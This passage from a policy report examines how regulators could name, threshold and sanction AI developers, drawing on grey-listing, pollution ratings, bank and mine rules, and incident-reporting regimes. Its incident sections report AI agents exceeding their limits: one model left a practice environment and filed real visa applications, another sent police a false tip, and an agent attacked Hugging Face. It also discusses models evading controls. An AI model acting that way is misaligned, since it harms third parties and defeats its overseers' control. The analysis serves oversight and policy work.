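Banks react to grey-listing, even though it restricts no transactions, because business with a listed country means more checks and more legal risk. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimated the effect on capital flows in 89 mostly emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017. Many other things affect these flows, such as American interest rates and a country's credit rating, so they used the lasso, a statistical technique that selects the relevant control variables from a long list. They found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP when a country was grey-listed. Earlier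 researchers, using other data and methods, had mostly found small effects or none.

*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) gives a newer, lower estimate of the fall in inflows, 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. It is lower partly because Lagarda and Verastegui wanted to isolate the effect of the formal announcement, which banks can see coming during the long evaluation. They compared short periods just before and after publication and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. The official label therefore still moved money, even though banks had already had months to learn about the country's problems.

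This is encouraging for anyone who wants to list AI developers, whose failures are often in the news before an agency acts. But the grey list works through banks, whose compliance departments look up the FATF's lists and adjust their checks accordingly. Few buyers of AI have anything similar. An AI list would probably have more effect if large customers, insurers and lenders wrote it into their purchasing and lending rules. The agency could encourage this by publishing entries in a machine-readable format, with stable labels and dates.

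A country that ignores the grey list may also be put on the black list, so the grey list's effect doesn't come from naming alone. Neither study shows that listed countries laundered less money. Lagarda and Verastegui state that they measured financial pressure, not a reduction in crime. A list of AI developers could likewise cost a company a great deal of money without making its models safer.

Lagarda and Verastegui found the largest losses in emerging economies and in countries that were more open to trade and foreign capital. By analogy, a developer that depends on outside funding should be more exposed than one with a rich parent company. The analogy is limited because a developer, unlike a country, can move its headquarters or rename its products.

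### Indonesia's colour ratings

Evidence on companies, rather than countries, comes from a pollution programme called PROPER. In 1995 Indonesia's environmental agency began to rate factories by colour: gold and green for those that did better than the law required, blue for those that complied, red for those that fell short and black for the worst. The agency first published the names of the good performers and gave the others about six months to improve before publishing their ratings too.

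García, Sterner and Afsah (2007), in *Public Disclosure of Industrial Pollution*, compared water pollution from rated factories with that from a control group. They estimated that the rating programme reduced two standard measures of organic pollution by about 32 percent. Factories with poor records responded most, and the response began at once.

Publicity was only part of the reason. Blackman, Afsah and Ratunanda (2004), in *How Do Public Disclosure Pollution Control Programs Work?*, surveyed the factories and concluded that the ratings also helped by telling managers about their own emissions and how to reduce them. Frontier developers usually know more about their models than any regulator does, so a list of AI developers would mostly lack this benefit. Measurement would also be harder. An inspector can compare a waste water sample with a legal limit, but has no such sample for the risk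 that a model will help someone build a weapon.

An AI agency could easily copy this order of publication by first naming the developers that met the norm and privately telling the others what their entries will say and when they will appear. Those developers would have a reason to act before customers read about them, and they could point out the agency's mistakes in time for it to correct them.

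### Grades for AI developers

Private organizations already grade AI developers publicly. The best-known grades come from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from advanced AI. For its AI Safety Index, independent experts grade companies on risk assessment, governance and existential safety, among other areas. The existential safety grade covers companies' plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

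In the July 2025 edition, the highest overall grade was Anthropic's C+. In December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both had a C+. No company scored above a D for existential safety in either edition. Some weaker companies improved, including DeepSeek, which went from an F to a D. But the two editions cannot show that the grades caused any change, because new laws and codes were taking effect at the same time and all the leading companies were graded, which leaves no comparison group.

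Critics who track individual promises have come closer to documenting a company's response to criticism. OpenAI's 2023 plan for handling severe risks promised a public scorecard with the risk level in each category it tracked, such as cybersecurity. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, it stated only that the model scored no higher than medium in any category. Critics repeatedly pointed out that the individual scores were missing. OpenAI then added a short section with an overall risk level, which still fell short of its promise. In August it published a full report with the evaluation results and the score for each category.

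This sequence fits the view that naming works, although OpenAI may have planned to publish the report anyway. OpenAI responded differently when questioned about a more expensive promise. In July 2023 it announced that over four years it would dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence. When US senators publicly asked a year later whether it would keep this promise, OpenAI replied that the commitment was to AI safety in general and had never been for one team alone. This reading was broader than the original promise, and OpenAI gave no figures that would let anyone check whether it was keeping it.

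Naming alone should work best for duties of disclosure and worst for duties that delay a release, because a company has reason to give in when it expects the publicity to hurt it more than the change would. Publishing a report costs a developer little, while giving up a fifth of its computing power is very expensive. Animal-welfare campaigners won promises from most large food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and those companies could estimate the cost because it was a higher price for one ingredient. A frontier developer that delays a model by two months does not know whether it will lose a few sales or its competitive position. But close competition also makes bad publicity more damaging, because losing even a few researchers or customers to a rival may matter.

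### A simulated regulator

With so few companies to study, one way to compare naming with formal sanctions is to simulate them. Dave and colleagues built a simulation with six fictional developers, 51 groups of customers, four kinds of funder, a news outlet and a regulator. Each run has 40 rounds, each representing a month. The decisions of the developers, funders and regulator are made by language models in some runs and by fixed rules in others.

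The regulator can choose from several measures, including a published advisory and a sanction. Dave and colleagues set the effect of each by hand:

| Measure | Effect written into the simulation |
|---|---|
| Advisory | Cautious and business customers place 10 percent less trust in public leaderboards, down to a minimum |
| Sanction | The developer's research becomes less efficient, funders give it 10 percent less, and its risk of an incident falls by a quarter while the sanction lasts |

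The simulation does not isolate the effect of advisories or of sanctions. All the reported runs use the same regulator, so they don't compare one that only issues advisories with one that only imposes sanctions, or with no regulator. The main experiment varies whether the tests that score the models are public or secret.

The design would also make such a comparison hard to interpret. The advisory lowers customers' trust in leaderboards in general, so it does not directly hurt the company it concerns. When language models run the developers, their instructions never mention the regulator's actions, so a developer cannot be deterred by a listing or respond to one. Under the fixed rules, a developer moves money from research to safety after any measure against it, and it moves as much after an advisory as after a sanction. Dave and colleagues describe the simulation as a source of hypotheses,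 not a prediction. To test naming, a researcher would have to tell the simulated developers about advisories, let customers react to the company named, and run the same starting conditions with each measure switched on and off.

In one of their example runs, a critical incident reduced the leading developer's market share by 36 percentage points in a single round, and the regulator did not order an audit until five rounds later. If real customers behaved like this, a late official listing would add little to the news that had already driven them away.

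### Naming a company during an investigation

An agency can name a company sooner by announcing that it has opened an investigation. In February 2024 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority proposed to do this whenever it judged publicity to be in the public interest. Until then it had named firms under investigation only in exceptional circumstances. It argued that earlier publicity would deter others and encourage witnesses to come forward. Financial firms and politicians objected that a firm could lose customers over an investigation and later be cleared.

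In November 2024 the FCA offered to give firms ten business days' notice and to consider the harm to them. This did not persuade its critics, and in March 2025 the FCA dropped the plan and kept the old test. It went ahead with narrower changes, such as confirming investigations that others have already made public and describing some investigations without naming the firm.

The critics had a good argument about deterrence as well as fairness. Suppose an agency can't yet tell careless developers from careful ones, and investigates 80 percent of the careless and 40 percent of the careful. If it names every developer at the start of its investigation, *p* − *q* is 0.4 and the loss from being named has to exceed 2.5. If it waits, and finds a breach at 60 percent of the careless developers and, by mistake, at 5 percent of the careful ones, *p* − *q* is 0.55 and the loss only has to exceed about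 1.8. Waiting can therefore deter more, as in this invented example, even though the agency names fewer careless developers.

Naming a developer before an investigation ends is easier to justify when customers can use the warning to protect themselves. A bank, for example, would want to know right away if a developer's agents might be leaking client files. Early naming is less urgent when a developer has only failed to file a report.

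A leak can make an investigation public before the agency chooses to. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), from Axios, reports that the US Federal Trade Commission had been investigating AI developers for weeks before the New York Post broke the story in September 2026. On September 30 an official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters. An AI agency should decide in advance what it will confirm after a leak, and the FCA's narrower policy is a reasonable model. The agency should also announce when an investigation ends without a finding, at least if the public knows it began. Whether a company can sue over the damage to its reputation is a separate legal question.

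### How naming can fail

Some companies do not mind being named. Meta itself announced that it would not sign the EU code, which it probably would not have done if it had expected the news to hurt it. A label is unlikely to change the conduct of a company that is proud of its position, and if a government repeats the label every quarter without a penalty, other developers will learn that they can ignore it too.

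Naming can also hurt companies that did nothing wrong. After Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests came to light in 2015, reputational damage cost other German carmakers an estimated 34.6 percent of their annual US sales, or 23.5 percent after counting the customers they gained from Volkswagen, according to research that Dave and colleagues cite. Buyers might similarly treat one developer's failure as proof that no AI company is safe, which would hurt careful developers too. This is less likely if the list names the specific breach and also shows which developers met the norm.

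A false designation does lasting damage even if the agency corrects it. Lagarda and Verastegui found that after countries left the grey list, they recovered only 40 to 70 percent of the lost flows, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. A start-up that loses its main customer over an error could go out of business before the agency corrects it.

Developers may also try to raise their grade without fixing the problem. Lagarda and Verastegui cite research by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that grey-listing can trap poorer countries in cycles of superficial compliance. A developer could similarly respond to a low grade by publishing a longer safety framework and changing nothing in its laboratory. One answer is to keep part of the test secret. In the simulation by Dave and colleagues, secret tests narrowed the gap between a model's score and how well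 it served users on 10 of 13 benchmarks, but widened it on the other three. The secret version of a medical test, for instance, gave more credit for general reasoning, at which the developers were already strong, so their scores rose although their models had become no better at serving medical users. An agency that grades with secret tests therefore has to check that they still measure what it intends to grade.

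Finally, a negative listing can work as advertising. If an agency writes that a model is too good at finding security flaws, some readers will want to buy it, and investors may take the warning as official proof of a technical lead. Being listed for having too few restrictions can also help a developer that sells its product as unrestricted. An agency gives such a company much less to boast about if it writes that the model was "released without the required cybersecurity assessment" than if it calls the model dangerously capable.

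## Setting the threshold that triggers a sanction

An agency that only names developers can publish any breach it can prove, however small. If a formal sanction follows, the law must also specify which breaches trigger it and how strong the evidence must be. A low threshold will penalize careful developers along with careless ones, but a high one may delay sanctions until people have been hurt.

### Candidate triggers

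The simplest trigger is a single grave event. A draft federal bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress comes close to this. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model. Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading developers have recently disclosed did harm on that scale. A sanction that waited for such an event would not yet have applied to anyone. The bill's trigger can apply before any harm occurs because it concerns risk, but officials would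 have to convince a judge that a disaster was likely.

A count of lesser breaches, such as three late reports in two years, catches a developer that is often careless but has not yet caused a disaster. Regulators should divide the count by the number of models the developer releases, since a company that releases ten models a year has ten times as many chances to be late as a company that releases one. Frontier developers release so few models that one mistake can change even this rate a great deal.

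Missed deadlines are the easiest breaches to prove, but they are weak evidence of danger. A small fine or an entry on the public list therefore suits them better than a suspension.

Refusing to give the agency access must itself trigger a sanction. If skipping a test leads to a suspension but refusing to show the test records has no penalty, a developer that skipped the test will refuse. But a developer can have an honest reason to refuse, such as protecting its model files from theft. The agency should therefore specify the records it wants, offer a secure way to inspect them and set a deadline. It can then treat a refusal as a breach.

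The last candidate is a failed evaluation. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing* that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to develop biological weapons. If a model failed a set of these tests, its developer would stop training and deploying it. Other developers would also pause work on similar models until precautions were in place. One version of the scheme makes this a legal duty. Alaga and Schuett want a very high threshold because a pause is so intrusive, but they also want few dangerous models to pass. They leave open how to balance these aims. They also leave open which models count as similar, and therefore which companies would have to pause because of a rival's test result.

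A failed evaluation differs from the other triggers because the developer may have done nothing wrong. A company that tests thoroughly and finds a dangerous ability has done what the norm requires. If the agency puts the company on a negative list for this, other developers will have a reason to test less thoroughly. The result should trigger precautions, such as a delayed release, and the agency should list only developers that ignore them.

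### Fixed rules and official discretion

A legislature can write the trigger into the law or let officials decide case by case. Case-by-case decisions have already drawn complaints. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asserts that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", but it gives no examples. The official framework for reviewing models is voluntary, so some developers may have held back a model under pressure rather than on an order. Either way, developers can't adjust their conduct to meet criteria they don't know, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat competing developers alike.

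Fixed rules solve both problems, but companies can aim to stay just inside a published limit, which is why the US workplace safety agency kept its cut-off for press releases secret. A fixed rule also can't cover a danger that nobody foresaw when the legislature wrote the rule.

ARI proposes fixed rules, plus an emergency power for dangers the rules don't yet cover. Each developer would have to state in its safety framework which test results or model behaviour would require it to act, including the conditions for stopping development or deployment. The California and New York laws allow a company to set itself a lax limit, which federal minimum standards would prevent. Under the emergency power, senior officials named in the law could order a temporary halt. To keep the order in force, they would have to go to court quickly with substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

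ARI's plan would halt further development or deployment when the developer and the government disagree about whether a precaution is adequate, until they resolve the dispute. This gives the developer a strong reason to produce evidence quickly. But it also gives officials more power than it first appears to, because an official could hold up a model just by continuing to disagree. The halt therefore needs a time limit and a written reason as much as the emergency order does.

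Another compromise is a rule that applies by default, with exceptions that officials must justify in writing. Officials keep some discretion but have to use it openly, and doing nothing is no longer the easiest choice.

### How sure the agency needs to be

An agency rarely knows for certain that a developer is in breach. Let *p* be the probability that it is, given the evidence. (In the deterrence condition, *p* was instead the chance of catching a careless developer.) Let *L* be the harm a sanction would prevent if the developer is in breach, and *C* the harm done by sanctioning a developer that did nothing wrong.

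If the agency acts, it can expect to avert harm worth *pL* and to cause unjustified harm worth (1 − *p*)*C*. Acting is better than waiting when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*

which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If a mistaken sanction would do as much harm as a correct one would prevent, the agency needs to be more than 50 percent sure that the developer failed the safety norms before imposing it. The threshold rises to 80 percent if a mistaken sanction would do four times as much harm as a correct one would prevent.

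Suppose the agency suspects that a developer released a model without testing whether it helps people make biological weapons. The figures below are invented.

| Measure | *C*, cost if the developer is innocent | *L*, harm averted if it is not | Required *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming | $20 million | $30 million | 40% |
| Two-week interim measure | $50 million | $200 million | 20% |
| One-year ban | $2 billion | $500 million | 80% |

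The interim measure requires the least certainty because it stops the possible danger at once and costs an innocent company only two weeks of sales. Naming costs the company less but also prevents less harm, since the model stays on sale. The ban could put an innocent developer out of business, and it prevents only the harm that would remain after a short pause had given the developer time to run the missing test.

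The order changes if the breach concerns only paperwork. A two-week pause over a late form might avert harm worth $1 million but cost an innocent developer $50 million, so the agency would have to be 98 percent sure of the breach. *L* also falls almost to zero if the developer has published the model's files and thousands of people have downloaded them, because they can keep using the model after the developer is sanctioned.

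Catastrophic risk makes the formula easy to abuse. If an official claims that a model could cause $100 billion in damage and that a ban would prevent it, the required *p* for the $2 billion ban drops to 2 percent, and a vague suspicion would be enough. The argument that a small chance of an enormous loss justifies a costly precaution supports a short pause much better than a ban, since the agency can use the pause to check the estimate. A legislature can also limit the effect of inflated estimates by requiring evidence for *L* as well as for *p*, or by setting a minimum *p* for each sanction, regardless of the estimated harm.

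### False designations among twenty developers

The agency's tests determine how sure it can be that a developer is in breach, and a test that looks accurate can still produce many false designations. Suppose 4 of 20 developers are in breach, and the agency's test flags 90 percent of those in breach (its sensitivity) and clears 90 percent of the others (its specificity). On average, the test would flag 3.6 developers that are in breach and 1.6 that are not, so about 31 percent of the flags would be false.

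On average the test flags 3.6 of the 4 developers in breach and 1.6, or 10 percent, of the 16 that did nothing wrong. So 31 percent of the 5.2 designations are false, and a flagged developer has a 69 percent chance of being in breach. By the invented figures above, that chance is high enough to name the developer and impose an interim measure, but not to impose a ban.

Now suppose the agency acts only when two independent tests, each as accurate as the first, both flag a developer. On average, it then correctly flags 81 percent of the developers in breach, or 3.24, and wrongly flags 1 percent of the innocent ones, or 0.16. Only about 5 percent of designations are false, but the agency misses an average of 0.76 breaches instead of 0.4.

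In this example, the second test does not weaken deterrence, which depends on the gap between a careless developer's chance of being listed and a careful one's. The gap is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 with one test and 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.8 with two.

The benefit shrinks if the tests share a source of error. Two auditors who both rely on the same faulty log will make the same mistake, and so will two evaluators who misread the same clause of the norm. Suppose the second test simply repeats the first result half of the time and is independent otherwise. The share of false designations then falls only to about 20 percent:

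| Requirement | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of designations that are false | Breaches missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 3.6 | 1.6 | 31% | 0.4 |
| Two independent tests | 3.24 | 0.16 | 5% | 0.76 |
| Two tests, the second a repeat half of the time | 3.42 | 0.88 | 20% | 0.58 |

If the second test always gives the same result as the first, it adds no information, and the share stays at 31 percent. An agency that believes the two tests are independent may then ban a developer when the evidence justifies only a public entry. Different people should run the second test and, where possible, use different data, such as server logs from a cloud provider instead of the developer's own summary.

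The share of false designations also depends on how many developers are actually in breach. If only 1 of the 20 is, the same single test will on average flag 0.9 developers correctly and 1.9 wrongly, so about two-thirds of the designations will be false. As developers improve, that share will grow unless the agency changes its tests.

### Capital categories for banks

During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, US officials often let failing institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover. Congress responded in 1991 with *prompt corrective action*, a system of fixed triggers that bank regulators still use. It sorts banks by their capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or the insurance fund have to. The main measure in the table is capital as a share of assets weighted by risk, but regulators also use several other ratios.

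| Category | Capital | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | Limits on some kinds of deposit |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | A plan to restore capital, normally within 45 days, and limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Further measures, such as selling new shares or replacing managers |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | A receiver or conservator within 90 days |

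The 90-day rule is a default with written exceptions. The regulator must put a critically undercapitalized bank into receivership or conservatorship within 90 days, unless it documents why another course would work better and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation agrees. Regulators can also be stricter than a bank's capital level alone would require. After notice and an opportunity for a hearing, they can treat a bank that is run unsafely as if it were one capital category lower, even if its capital looks adequate.

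The system still acted too late in the financial crisis. A 2011 review by the US Government Accountability Office found that, since 2008, every bank that entered the process because of weak capital and then failed had cost the insurance fund money. These losses were about as large a share of the banks' assets as the losses at failed banks that had not gone through the process. Capital is a late signal because bad loans, weak earnings and poor management usually appear first. Supervisors could act on those earlier signs but did so inconsistently. Silicon Valley Bank was officially well capitalized until it collapsed in March 2023.

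Deaths and large financial losses are late indicators for an AI developer, as capital is for a bank, because they appear after the safety work has failed. Skipped tests, unresolved audit findings and near-misses appear earlier, so a trigger that includes them has a better chance of preventing harm. When Congress wrote the capital categories, banks already calculated their capital every quarter under common accounting rules. Frontier developers have no common measure of safety, so the numerical thresholds in an AI ladder would have to be based on simpler counts, such as the number of overdue corrections.

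### Patterns of violations in mines

The US mine-safety law of 1977 bases its trigger on repeated violations. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) sends a notice to any mine with a *pattern of violations* that are "significant and substantial", meaning reasonably likely to cause a reasonably serious injury. If an inspector finds another such violation within 90 days of the notice, MSHA must order miners out of the affected area until the operator has corrected it. Every further such violation leads to another withdrawal order.

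In 2010 the Labor Department's inspector general reported that MSHA had never successfully exercised this power in 32 years. One reason was a 1990 regulation under which MSHA counted only violations that had become final. Operators could keep a violation out of the count for years by contesting it, and after Congress raised penalties in 2006 they contested many more. Another reason was that MSHA sent a warning letter before the notice itself, and a mine that received the letter could avoid the notice by reducing its serious violations for a few months.

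In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. A computer error had kept the mine off the list of mines due for a warning letter. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) issued its first two lasting pattern-of-violations notices a year later. In 2013 it changed the rule, abolishing the warning letter and counting violations as soon as inspectors cite them, without waiting for appeals to end. MSHA also publishes its screening criteria so that operators can check how close they are to meeting them. The first criterion in one set is at least 50 serious violations in 12 months.

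MSHA ends a mine's pattern-of-violations notice if an inspection of the entire mine finds no significant and substantial violations, or if 90 days pass after the notice without a withdrawal order. The first condition is hard to meet for a large mine that has already received a withdrawal order, because one such violation anywhere in the mine keeps the notice in force.

The 2013 reform sped up designations but accepted that more would be false, because some contested violations will turn out to be mistakes. An AI agency faces the same choice, and a frontier developer can afford to contest every finding. A reasonable compromise would count contested breaches towards naming and other mild consequences but require a decision on them before a ban. Whenever a developer won an appeal, the agency would also have to recalculate at once whether it still met the threshold. As Upper Big Branch showed,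 someone must also check that the system flags the companies it should.

### Audits and evaluations as evidence

A trigger for sanctioning AI developers needs evidence that an agency can obtain regularly, and audits are one source. ARI distinguishes between whether a developer follows its own framework and whether that framework meets the federal minimum. An outside auditor can answer the first question because it is largely a matter of fact. The second is a policy judgment that ARI would leave to the government.

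At first, the government would do all the examinations. If enough qualified auditors emerged, each developer would eventually have two auditors for each kind of risk, one it chose and one the government assigned. This arrangement resembles the two-test rule. The assigned auditor would have less reason to please the developer, so the two would be less likely to share errors. They would still share some errors if both relied on records the developer had selected.

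Evaluations of the model itself depend partly on luck when the test is of limited length, even though they seem more objective because they produce a number. Suppose a dangerous-capability test has 50 independent tasks, and 25 or more correct answers trigger a sanction. A model that would solve 45 percent of such tasks in the long run should fall below this threshold, but it will still reach 25 in more than a quarter of its attempts. Raising the threshold to 30 cuts this to about 2 percent, but a model with a long-run rate of 55 percent, which is above the original threshold, will then score below 30 about seven times in ten.

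The choice of method can matter as much as luck. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, estimates each model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. In June 2026 METR published three different values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not regard the figures as robust. If a law had set its threshold anywhere between the lowest and highest values, the model would have been over or under it depending on which value was used.

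If a sanction depends on an evaluation, the rules should specify the whole procedure in advance, including the tasks, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and the scoring method. The agency can ask another team to run a second evaluation when a result is near the threshold, and reserve automatic sanctions for results well beyond it.

### Incident reports

Incident reports can reveal failures that no test anticipated. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it, and New York's RAISE Act gives 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred. Under the EU Code of Practice, the time for a first report depends on the harm:

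| Serious incident under the EU code | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A deadline is useful as a trigger only if the law covers the right incidents. California's definition of an incident mostly covers events that have already injured or killed someone. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to evade controls and this materially raises catastrophic risk, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

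*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a recent Anthropic case in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August 2026. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the incident itself. Nobody was hurt, so the case probably falls outside California's definition, even though a model leaving its test environment is the kind of early warning that bank capital fails to provide.

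Federal guidance from October 2026 comes closer to covering it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defined a *control incident* as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions without instruction and compromises the controls its operator set. As Hoefer explains, an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if the main cause was an outsider manipulating the agent. A *control near-miss* stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The guidance is voluntary, so an agency could borrow the definitions but could not yet penalize anyone for failing to report.

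Whether a developer meets a deadline also depends on when the clock starts. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Counted from detection, Anthropic took perhaps a week or two, but the police complained of a delay of about two months. Starting at detection is fairer, because nobody can report what they don't know, but it rewards developers for monitoring their models badly. The law should therefore separately require developers to keep logs and review them regularly.

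### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026, to coordinate federal AI policy and recommend how to oversee the technology. The administration now calls AI "super intelligence." Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force. CISA has no seat on it, and experts consulted for *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) feared that this would hamper CISA's work with companies that run critical infrastructure.

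A few days after its creation, the Force told AI developers that they must disclose incidents immediately and quickly remedy any harm. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But they stated no penalty and no deadline in hours, and the Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on October 15. Two days later, Clayton said the Force was considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk, 2026). He also said, "If your product does that, you are responsible", rejecting the idea that developers are not responsible for what autonomous systems do.

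On November 12 the Force met again and discussed relief from liability, but accounts differ on who would receive it. Bloomberg, as relayed by the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk, cited an unnamed official who said the Force had asked agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, to encourage AI companies to report them. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* instead links the legal protection to critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies. For AI developers, it mentions only progress on national reporting standards.

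The Force's words support the second account. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* quotes its concern for "organizations that only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place". The Force encouraged regulators not to take enforcement action against such companies when AI had overwhelmed their defences. This would help a bank that reported an attack by an AI agent, but it would help the agent's developer only if attackers had broken into the developer's own systems.

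Developers still have reasons to fear making a report. Andrew Ferguson, who helps lead the Force, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating AI companies. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a new group at the Justice Department that will be the department's main contact with the Force and develop guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct involving AI. Before advising a company to send a report, its lawyers will want to know which of these bodies can read it.

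### Why punishing reports discourages reporting

A useful report states what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that a prosecutor or someone suing the company would want to prove the same things. Many companies have been slow to come forward. Constantin (2026) notes in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that developers disclosed a series of similar escapes after an OpenAI agent attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer. The disclosures often came weeks or months late, and some came only after independent researchers had found the escapes.

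Suppose a developer discovers an incident that outsiders have a one-in-four chance of uncovering. If it hides the incident and outsiders find it, the sanction costs $40 million, so hiding has an expected cost of $10 million. A developer that thinks only about money will report the incident if reporting costs less than that. It will stay silent if reporting also brings a $40 million sanction.

The agency can lower the sanction for prompt reports, but this may not be enough. If the report also leads to lawsuits that cost $15 million, the developer will hide the incident even when the agency promises no sanction. But if whistleblowers, outside researchers and auditors raise the chance of discovery to one in two, hiding the incident has an expected cost of $20 million, and reporting it is cheaper as long as the agency's sanction stays below $5 million.

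A trigger that counts reported incidents can also punish developers for monitoring their models well. Suppose two developers' models each cause ten incidents a year. The first developer monitors its models well and reports eight, while the second notices and reports two. A rule that sanctions any developer with more than five reported incidents would sanction only the first. The count should instead cover incidents that the developer concealed, reported late or failed to correct.

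Aviation has long had a way to address pilots' fear of reporting their own mistakes. Pilots can send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). If a pilot files within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a penalty for an inadvertent violation, even if it learns of the violation some other way. This protection does not cover accidents, crimes, or pilots with another violation in the previous five years.

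An AI law could use similar limits. If a developer promptly reported an incident, the agency would not treat the report as grounds for a sanction, but it could still act on evidence from elsewhere. The developer would lose this protection if a second incident had the same cause. Without that condition, a developer could keep reporting the same failure and never fix it.

Protection against private lawsuits has to come from the legislature. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a partial model, because it protects companies that share information about digital threats with each other and the government. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a stopgap measure keeps the act's liability protections in force only until December 11, 2026, and that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress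 to extend them through 2035. A lawsuit can begin years after a report, so the protection for AI incident reports should cover every report filed while the law is in force, even if the law later expires.

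## Choosing the sanction

When a developer crosses the trigger threshold, the agency must choose a sanction. A mild one may not outweigh what the developer gained from the breach, but a severe one can hurt customers who did nothing wrong.

### Six sanctions from mild to severe

| Sanction | Who can impose it now | Who else it hurts | Can the agency reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Any regulator | Almost nobody, if it stays private | Yes |
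| Fine | The European Commission; California's attorney general; New York's from January 2027 | Shareholders, and customers if prices rise | Yes, by repaying it |
| Loss of government contracts | Governments, as buyers | Agencies and contractors that use the model | Partly, since rivals may have won the contracts by then |
| Loss of chips or cloud computing | The US government, through export controls on foreign companies | Chip makers, cloud companies and the developer's customers | Partly, since the developer can't recover the lost time |
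| Restriction of a model | The European Commission | Businesses that have built products on the model | Yes, though some customers will have left |
| Suspension of training | Nobody has an express power under the EU's AI Act or the California and New York laws | Staff and investors | Partly, since training can resume but a lost lead may be gone |

The order is only approximate. A developer that sells mostly to consumers would hardly notice the loss of government contracts, but a large fine could hurt it badly. Governments like excluding developers from contracts because they can often do it without a new safety law, as the order against DeepSeek showed. They can also do it for other purposes, as when the US government excluded Anthropic from defence purchasing.

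The right sanction depends partly on whether the danger comes from a model still in training or one already on sale. Suspending training does not interrupt customers' current service, and the developer can later resume from a saved copy of the partly trained model. A suspension may therefore hurt outsiders less than a recall does, even if the developer loses its lead. But it does nothing about a dangerous model that is already on sale. Recalling that model removes the danger if it runs only on the developer's servers, but a hospital that relies on the model for record-keeping loses access the same day. An agency can limit this damage by barring only new customers at first, or by having the developer switch off only the dangerous feature.

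### Chips in exchange for oversight

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that governments make access to advanced chips conditional on accepting oversight. A developer would have to notify the government before a very large training run. Later it might also have to submit a risk assessment, protect its model files against theft and allow audits of its data centres. A developer that refused could not accumulate enough chips for a very large run.

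One auditing method would send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip responds too late, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing.

The proposal relies on the small number of companies that make advanced chips. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the nuclear-related goods under international export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. A government therefore needs only a few suppliers to cooperate.

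Refusing to sell new chips works slowly against a developer that already owns many. Cutting off its access to cloud computing works at once, but its customers would lose service too, because developers run finished models on the same cloud chips. Belfield assumes that progress will continue to depend on ever more computing power, and acknowledges that the case for his scheme would be much weaker if developers found far more efficient methods or could spread training over many small sites. Calder's hypothetical model, which took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, would already fall below his threshold of 10²⁶.

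### The enforcement pyramid

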